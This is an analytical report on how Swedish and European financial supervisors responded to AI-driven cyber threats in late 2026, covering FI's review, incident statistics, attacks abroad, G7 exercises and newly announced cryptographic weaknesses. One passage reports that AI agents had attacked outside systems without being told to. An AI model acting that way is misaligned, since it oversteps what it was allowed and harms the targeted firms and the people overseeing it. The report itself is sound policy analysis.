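A plan with a deadline forces a bank to make decisions it could otherwise put off. The bank has to write down what it will do, who is responsible and what it will cost, and the supervisor can later compare this with what happened. The yearly review supports this approach. If 92% of the banks the ECB supervises have weaknesses even though the law already requires them to manage ICT risk, reminding them of it again will probably not change much.

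Collecting plans also lets a supervisor see conflicts between them that no bank can see alone. If 70 of the 110 plans named the same company to call after an attack, for example, that company could not help all 70 banks in the same week. The ECB can find such a conflict by comparing the plans. FI and the Riksbank could not, because they made a general request and received nothing to compare.

Preparing plans is also a burden, as the ECB acknowledged when it postponed its questionnaire. The staff who write them are often the ones who would otherwise repair the systems. Some banks may also pay consultants to produce a convincing document. Colliander cites a Spanish newspaper's report that Spain's former savings banks hired KPMG to prepare a plan against threats like Mythos. That may be money well spent if the banks lack expertise, but a good plan is not evidence that they install patches any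 faster.

The banks had 116 days to deliver their plans, and the ECB was still reviewing them more than a month after the deadline. Denmark's supervisor warned that preparations from before the summer could be out of date by August. If so, a plan finished in October could be out of date before the ECB comments on it. A general request avoids this problem only because it contains so little detail.

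FI would also find it hard to use the ECB's method for every firm in Sweden. It sent its 2024 questionnaire on AI to 278 firms. If it asked all of them for a plan and spent two working days on each, the work would take one specialist 556 working days, or about two and a half years. Advice like the AFM's is a better use of time for the smallest firms, while a large bank can reasonably produce a plan.

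Neither approach has yet been shown to reduce successful attacks or shorten outages. To compare them fairly, supervisors would need to know how long banks took to install critical patches before July and how long they take now. The ECB could ask its banks for those figures in the February questionnaire, and FI could ask Handelsbanken for them.

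## FI's review and the autumn stability reports, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026 FI announced that it would examine how Swedish financial firms protect themselves against attacks by advanced AI models. Eight weeks later it reported the preliminary finding that firms knew about the threat but had mainly reinforced their existing defences. In November FI and the Riksbank also published new stability reports, in which AI was more prominent than in the May editions. By then attackers in several countries were using AI tools on a larger scale, mostly with familiar methods.

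### The review announced on 29 September

The review covers banks, insurers and the companies that run financial infrastructure, and FI's staff visit the firms they examine. FI wanted to understand better how firms see the threat and what they are doing about it, now and in the longer term, according to a news agency report in Realtid. FI said it began the review because several AI models had proved able during the year to automate much of a cyberattack. AI agents had also attacked outside systems without being told to in the preceding months, and OpenAI had just paused the training of its models until it had adequate safeguards.

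Erik Wingstrand, who heads FI's supervision of ICT risks, said that firms themselves had to make sure they could handle the threat. When the news agency asked whether firms needed to take AI more seriously, he replied that they might have to take further measures. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) quotes a more positive comment from FI's press release, in which he said that firms were taking these questions very seriously. Both statements can be true, because a board can take AI very seriously and still not know how many patches its staff can install in a week.

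The site visits go further than anything FI announced in July. A bank may have a written policy, for example, that the duty manager can close the login page at night. During a visit, FI can ask the duty manager whether this is true and how long closing the page would take. DORA and Swedish law also let FI demand the documents behind the answers.

Press reports of the announcement give neither the number of firms nor a date for the final results. If FI visited only six large banks, for example, it would learn little about small insurers, and the ESRB was especially worried about small institutions.

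### The weaknesses FI already knew about

By May, FI had surveyed the resilience of 50 banks, insurers, payment institutions and trading venues. It concluded that many Swedish financial firms did not meet DORA's requirements. Colliander recalled in October that some of the shortcomings were in firms' continuity, crisis and recovery plans.

The July joint statement did not mention this, although Almenberg told firms in it to assume that disruptions would occur. By then, FI knew that many firms lacked adequate plans for disruptions. It could have told all firms which parts of the plans were most often missing. This would have required no new rule and would have helped small insurers that did not know where to start.

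The May survey also helps explain the September review. A firm that can't restore its systems after an ordinary failure is unlikely to do so during a fast attack on several firms at once, so FI had reason to check recovery plans however dangerous the newest models turned out to be.

### What the review has found so far

FI included the preliminary results in its stability report of 24 November. Firms were aware of the threat but had mostly strengthened their existing defences, according to *FI: Externa leverantörer bakom nästan hälften av it-incidenterna* (Colliander, 2026). FI had not published a final result by early December.

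It is hard to tell whether this is good or bad news. A bank that now installs critical patches in three days instead of three weeks has only strengthened an existing defence, but most specialists recommended doing that.

But some defences rest on the assumption that few firms will need help at once, which no longer holds. For example, paying an outside specialist for a faster response helps a bank little if many others call the same company that week. Judging the firms fairly would require knowing whether the reinforcements FI found depend on that assumption.

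In the autumn FI also surveyed about 270 financial firms on their own use of AI, nearly as many as the 278 it approached in 2024. It expected to finish the analysis in December. If the questions are similar, the answers will show whether more than a third of firms now have rules for employees' use of generative AI, and whether many more have started to use AI for defence.

### Serious incidents and outside suppliers

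Much of Finansinspektionen's November report, whose Swedish title translates as "Operational resilience increasingly important", deals with technology failures. According to its best-known figure, 48.7% of the serious ICT incidents that firms reported to FI, as DORA requires, between April 2025 and mid-October 2026 were linked to outside ICT suppliers.

Swedish financial firms use thousands of ICT suppliers. Most serve only a few firms, but about one in ten has at least 50 contracts spread over more than 20 firms. That implies there are at least a couple of hundred suppliers whose failure could affect more than 20 firms at once. FI found incidents that had hit several firms together.

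The number of contracts a supplier has is a poor guide to how much damage a failure would do. A supplier with 60 contracts for meeting-room software matters less than one with a single contract for a bank's payment system. FI therefore also looked at the services themselves. It found outsourced services where an outage could have serious consequences, the contract was complex, the supplier was hard to replace and the firm had too little control. FI said it would pay particular attention to such cases in its supervision.

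The Swedish share is high by European standards. According to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026), 29% of the roughly 3,400 major ICT incidents in the EU financial sector in 2025 originated with an outside supplier. In November, EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reported that the ECB put the share at around one in five for cyber incidents at euro area banks.

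Swedish firms may outsource more, and the three figures measure slightly different things. An incident can be "linked to" a supplier without having started there, FI's period is longer than a year, and the ECB counted only cyber incidents at banks. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Swedish firms choose worse suppliers than others do.

Shared suppliers can also raise the percentage. Suppose ten firms each have two serious failures of their own in a year, and a supplier they all use fails once. If every firm reports every failure separately, FI receives 30 reports, and ten of them, or 33%, concern the supplier. But the supplier caused only one of the 21 separate failures. Counting all ten reports is still reasonable for a supervisor interested in systemic risk, because ten firms had trouble on the same day, but the percentage would mislead a firm wondering how reliable its suppliers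 are.

FI reported that it had found more deviations from sound risk practice in general, but fewer in how the firms most important to the financial sector and to Sweden's total defence handle supplier risks. The general increase may be partly because FI has looked harder since DORA began to apply. The improvement at the most important firms is encouraging, but it does not show how smaller firms manage their suppliers.

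FI also described a newer risk from ICT suppliers, which may give their own AI agents broad access to customers' systems in order to maintain them. If one agent can change settings at 30 firms, an attacker who takes control of it can reach all 30, and a mistake by the agent could also affect them all. A firm that has carefully restricted its own employees' access could miss this risk because the agent belongs to the supplier. The firm could ask what the supplier's agents can do without a person's approval.

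### Few attacks among the reported incidents

Failures in firms' internal systems were the most common cause of the incidents. This is consistent with the supplier figure, because the most common cause can account for well under half of all incidents. Firms classed only a small share of the incidents as malicious, and most of the cyberattacks were attempts to overload a service with traffic.

The pattern is similar in the rest of the EU. Cyber incidents made up 10% of the major ICT incidents of 2025 (Sikder, 2026, *EU's First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread*). When a Swedish bank customer can't log in, a failed update or a broken server is a much more likely cause than a hacker.

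FI warned against concluding that the threat is low, because attackers can spend a long time mapping a firm's systems and preparing, and none of that appears in the incident reports. They can also overload a website to distract staff while they try to get in somewhere else. These warnings are sensible, but they make the statistics hard to use as evidence either way, since a low number of reported attacks could mean that there are few attackers or that many are still preparing.

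The period covered is another limitation. About two-thirds of it had passed before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it ended in mid-October, when AI-assisted attacks abroad had only just begun to increase. The data are a useful baseline, but they can't show whether frontier AI has made attacks on Swedish firms more common.

### How the two authorities' views changed between May and November

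The Riksbank published its Financial Stability Report 2026:2 on 30 November, six days after FI's report. The table compares the autumn assessments with those from the spring.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FI on the financial system | Stable, with stronger preparedness for crisis and war | Stable with good resilience, and preparedness still improving |
| FI on AI | Makes operational risks more important and could make risks harder to assess | Makes shocks to the global financial system more likely, and has raised the probability of system-wide cyberattacks |
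| Riksbank on the main risks | The war in the Middle East, followed by debt, valuations and cyber risk | Geopolitical tensions, advanced AI models and cyber threats, and higher and more volatile long-term interest rates |
| Riksbank on preparedness | Banks need to strengthen it urgently | Important to strengthen it, together with resilience |

FI's view of AI changed the most. In May it wrote mainly that the risks were important and complex, and in November it wrote that harmful events had become more likely. In its English summary of the November report, Finansinspektionen (2026) named AI before the geopolitical situation and the weak public finances of some large economies. Like the ESRB, FI pointed to models that find and exploit flaws with little human guidance. It added that several agents working in parallel can carry out more attacks, and can do so simultaneously.

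FI did not say how much more likely a system-wide attack had become. It referred to the ESRB's view that AI will favour attackers over defenders in the short to medium term, so the June warning had a modest effect on FI's own analysis.

The Riksbank had less room to strengthen its language because in May it had already named Mythos and told institutions to increase their capacity rapidly. In the summary of its May report, it linked the rise in cyber threats to geopolitical uncertainty, and its press conference slides covered cyber risk only after the war, public debt, non-bank finance and technology valuations. In November it put AI models and cyber threats in the opening sentence of its press release, *Förhöjda risker för den finansiella stabiliteten* ("Elevated risks to financial stability", 2026).

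The Riksbank still considered the financial system well placed to manage disruptions, according to The News International's *Swedish bank breaks silence on growing cyber threats* (2026). It was also concerned about AI's effect on markets, where investors' nervousness about how AI companies were paying for their expansion had contributed to recent volatility. A fall in technology shares could hurt Swedish savers and pension companies even without a cyberattack. The two risks could also coincide, and a bank that is losing money on its investments has less to spend on new systems.

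The Riksbank also adopted binding rules between the two reports. RegAlert's *Operational Resilience regulation in Sweden* lists regulations dated 11 November on companies of particular importance for payments during peacetime crises and heightened alert. They apply to commercial banks and market infrastructure from 1 January 2027. The rules are not specific to AI, and the Riksbank began preparing them before the ESRB's warning. They may still do more for payments during a large cyberattack than the July statement, because the companies must follow them.

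### Attacks since July

South Korean banks, including Shinhan Bank and KB Kookmin Bank, were among the first large banks to suffer attacks that the press linked to advanced AI. The attackers exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people. In October, Colliander summarised Korean press reports that the hackers had used advanced AI tools.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority received 38 reports of cyber incidents in October, the second-highest monthly figure in five years (Colliander 2026, *Cyberattackerna mot banker rusar*). This is a small number from a single month, and the reports don't show how many of the attackers used AI. British authorities responded by asking banks to prepare better for attacks and for recovering from them.

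At the end of October, hackers stole more than $6 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. Someone posing as a project manager had contacted a Binance software engineer through a job site and sent a work test that contained malicious code. In its November report, FI cited the theft as an example of how attackers can exploit weaknesses in a firm's own systems.

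AI played a smaller part in the Binance theft than the theft's timing might suggest. The attackers hijacked one of Binance's AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that none of the other steps needed AI. The false job offer, for example, is an old trick. The lesson for a Swedish bank is closer to FI's point about suppliers' agents, that an AI tool with wide access is itself worth attacking.

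On 23 November the Nordic technology press reported the FBI's findings on Artex, the tool that led Sweden's NCSC to issue new advice that week. Attackers were using it to automate attacks around the world, according to *«Løpsk» KI-verktøy brukes til å utføre cyberangrep i enorm skala* (Knudsen, 2026).

The next day the UK NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The UK NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

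On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The United States counts financial services as critical infrastructure, as well as energy, water and health care.

FI's incident data are the broadest evidence for Sweden, but they end too early to show the effect of most of these campaigns. In September, CERT-SE relayed a report of data theft from Revolut, which has Swedish customers, but the thieves used false emails. Firms report incidents to FI in confidence, so the public could take a long time to learn of an attack on a Swedish bank that customers did not notice.

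### How the ESRB's forecast compares with the autumn

In more than 70% of cases in 2026, software makers had barely managed to close a vulnerability before attackers exploited it, up 20 percentage points from 2025, according to IMF figures cited by Colliander. The figure appears to cover only vulnerabilities that attackers did exploit, and most vulnerabilities are never exploited. Even so, the increase is the trend the ESRB predicted when it wrote of collapsing time buffers for defenders.

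| What the ESRB expected | What happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Attackers need less time, money and skill | The UK NCSC found faster and cheaper attacks |
| Defenders have less time to install patches | The IMF's figure points the same way |
| Attackers benefit before defenders do | Attacks rose, but good security would have stopped nearly all of those the UK NCSC saw |
| Weakly defended firms suffer first | Unclear, since known victims include large South Korean banks and a large crypto exchange |
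| Many institutions fail together and the public loses confidence | Not in Sweden, where both authorities judged the financial system resilient in late November |

Evidence from the autumn supports the early steps of the ESRB's argument, about speed and cost, much better than the later ones, about contagion and panic. Systemic crises are rare whatever causes them, so it is unsurprising that the evidence for the later steps was little better in December than in June.

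The UK NCSC's findings fit poorly with the ESRB's description of a "paradigm shift". If ordinary good practice stops nearly all the attacks, a firm that has neglected it has more to gain from familiar measures than from new technology. However, the evidence may be biased, because investigators see only the attacks that someone detects, and the most sophisticated attackers may have escaped detection so far.

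The UK NCSC described criminals for whom cheap open models were enough, and European banks can use the same models. Europe's lack of access to the best models, which concerned the ESRB, therefore explains little of what happened in the autumn, though better access would still help banks prepare for more capable attackers later.

### The G7's planned exercises

On 16 October, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed in Bangkok, at the time of the IMF's annual meeting, to hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, said that deputy ministers had already discussed the idea and that ministers had now approved it.

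These will be tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis without touching real systems. According to Colliander, who cites Reuters, the authorities want to test how they would respond and then revise their crisis manuals. Private financial institutions may take part in some of the scenarios.

Such an exercise suits the decisions that the ESRB left open. For example, the organisers could announce that a critical patch is available for a program that 40 banks use, but that two banks have lost their payment systems after installing it. The supervisors would have to say whether the other 38 should install it. They might discover, before a real incident, that one country's authority would tell its banks to install the patch at once while another's would tell them to wait.

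A tabletop exercise can't show whether a bank can restore its systems, because the participants only have to say that they would. The day before the G7 decision, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said banks could no longer assume that their defences would withstand AI-driven attacks, and the Bank of England was working with them on thorough recovery plans.

Sweden is not in the G7 and has no seat of its own in these exercises. It may benefit indirectly, since Germany, France and Italy take part in both the G7 and the EU framework for large cyber incidents, where FI is Sweden's contact point. The Riksbank's new crisis function could also run the same scenario with Swedish banks, which would be a good test of how it divides the work with FI and the NCSC.

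### The cryptographic weaknesses announced on 5 December

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

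Britain's NCSC, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a method banks use widely online, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

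A weakness of this kind is harder to repair than the software flaws that worried the ESRB in June. A program's maker can correct a faulty line of code, but if the mathematics is weak, even an error-free program is vulnerable, and its users have to change to another algorithm. Both ends of a connection must support the new algorithm, so a bank can't switch until its customers' phones, its suppliers and other banks are ready.

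Electronic identification is the most familiar use of cryptography for Swedish customers. BankID, which the banks issue, lets people log in and approve payments with their phones. Such systems generally use digital signatures. The phone signs the customer's approval with a secret key it holds, and the receiving system checks the signature with a matching public key. The system is safe as long as nobody can work out the secret key from the public one.

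An attacker who could do that could approve a payment in someone else's name without that person's phone or code. The bank's records would show a valid signature, so the customer might struggle to prove that they had not approved the payment. The bank could still stop some fraud by limiting payments and checking for unusual transfers. Nothing public indicates that the announced weaknesses allow this, or that they affect BankID at all.

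A disruption to electronic identification would affect much more than banking, because people also use it for public services. Attackers were already targeting it before frontier AI. After an earlier series of attacks, Ulf Kristersson said as prime minister that attackers were increasingly aiming at "banks and bank identification systems", according to Computer Weekly. If the authorities had to suspend electronic identification while the banks replaced an algorithm, many customers could not approve payments online even though the payment systems were working.

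Encryption used to keep information secret raises a different problem, which FI had described eleven days before the announcement. Attackers can copy encrypted data today and decrypt them later. FI was thinking of quantum computers, but any new way of breaking an algorithm has the same effect. A one-time login code is useless after a few minutes, but a medical certificate that an insurer received this year may still be sensitive in 2050. Changing the algorithm next year will not protect copies already made.

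Card payments and transfers between banks also depend on cryptography, some of it built into cards, terminals and other equipment. Firms can update many programs remotely, but they may have to replace older equipment. A bank therefore needs to list where it uses each algorithm, which data must stay secret for many years, and which suppliers would have to make changes. The list is useful even if the bank doesn't yet know which algorithms are affected.

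FI had started this work before the AI companies made their announcement. In November Linda Löfgren, a head of department at FI, said organisations needed a "gradual and structured" transition to quantum-safe cryptography. According to Colliander, FI had told some firms that it would follow up on their progress. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, so firms that follow FI's advice are already preparing the right remedy.

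FI had asked for a gradual transition, but on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. Switching algorithms in a hurry can lock customers out of their accounts or stop payments, much as a badly tested patch can, while switching slowly leaves old algorithms in use for longer. Banks can't weigh these risks properly until they know which algorithms are weak and how much effort an attack would take.

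The US government knows more about this than a bank in Stockholm does, and it has briefed Britain. If Swedish authorities received the details much later, Swedish firms would have less time to prepare than American and British ones. That would be a new example of the gap between jurisdictions that the ESRB described in June. Representatives of the government, the Riksbank and FI were due to meet on 7 December, according to Techkoll's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* (2026). The meeting, planned before the announcement, gave them an early opportunity to decide who would ask for the details.
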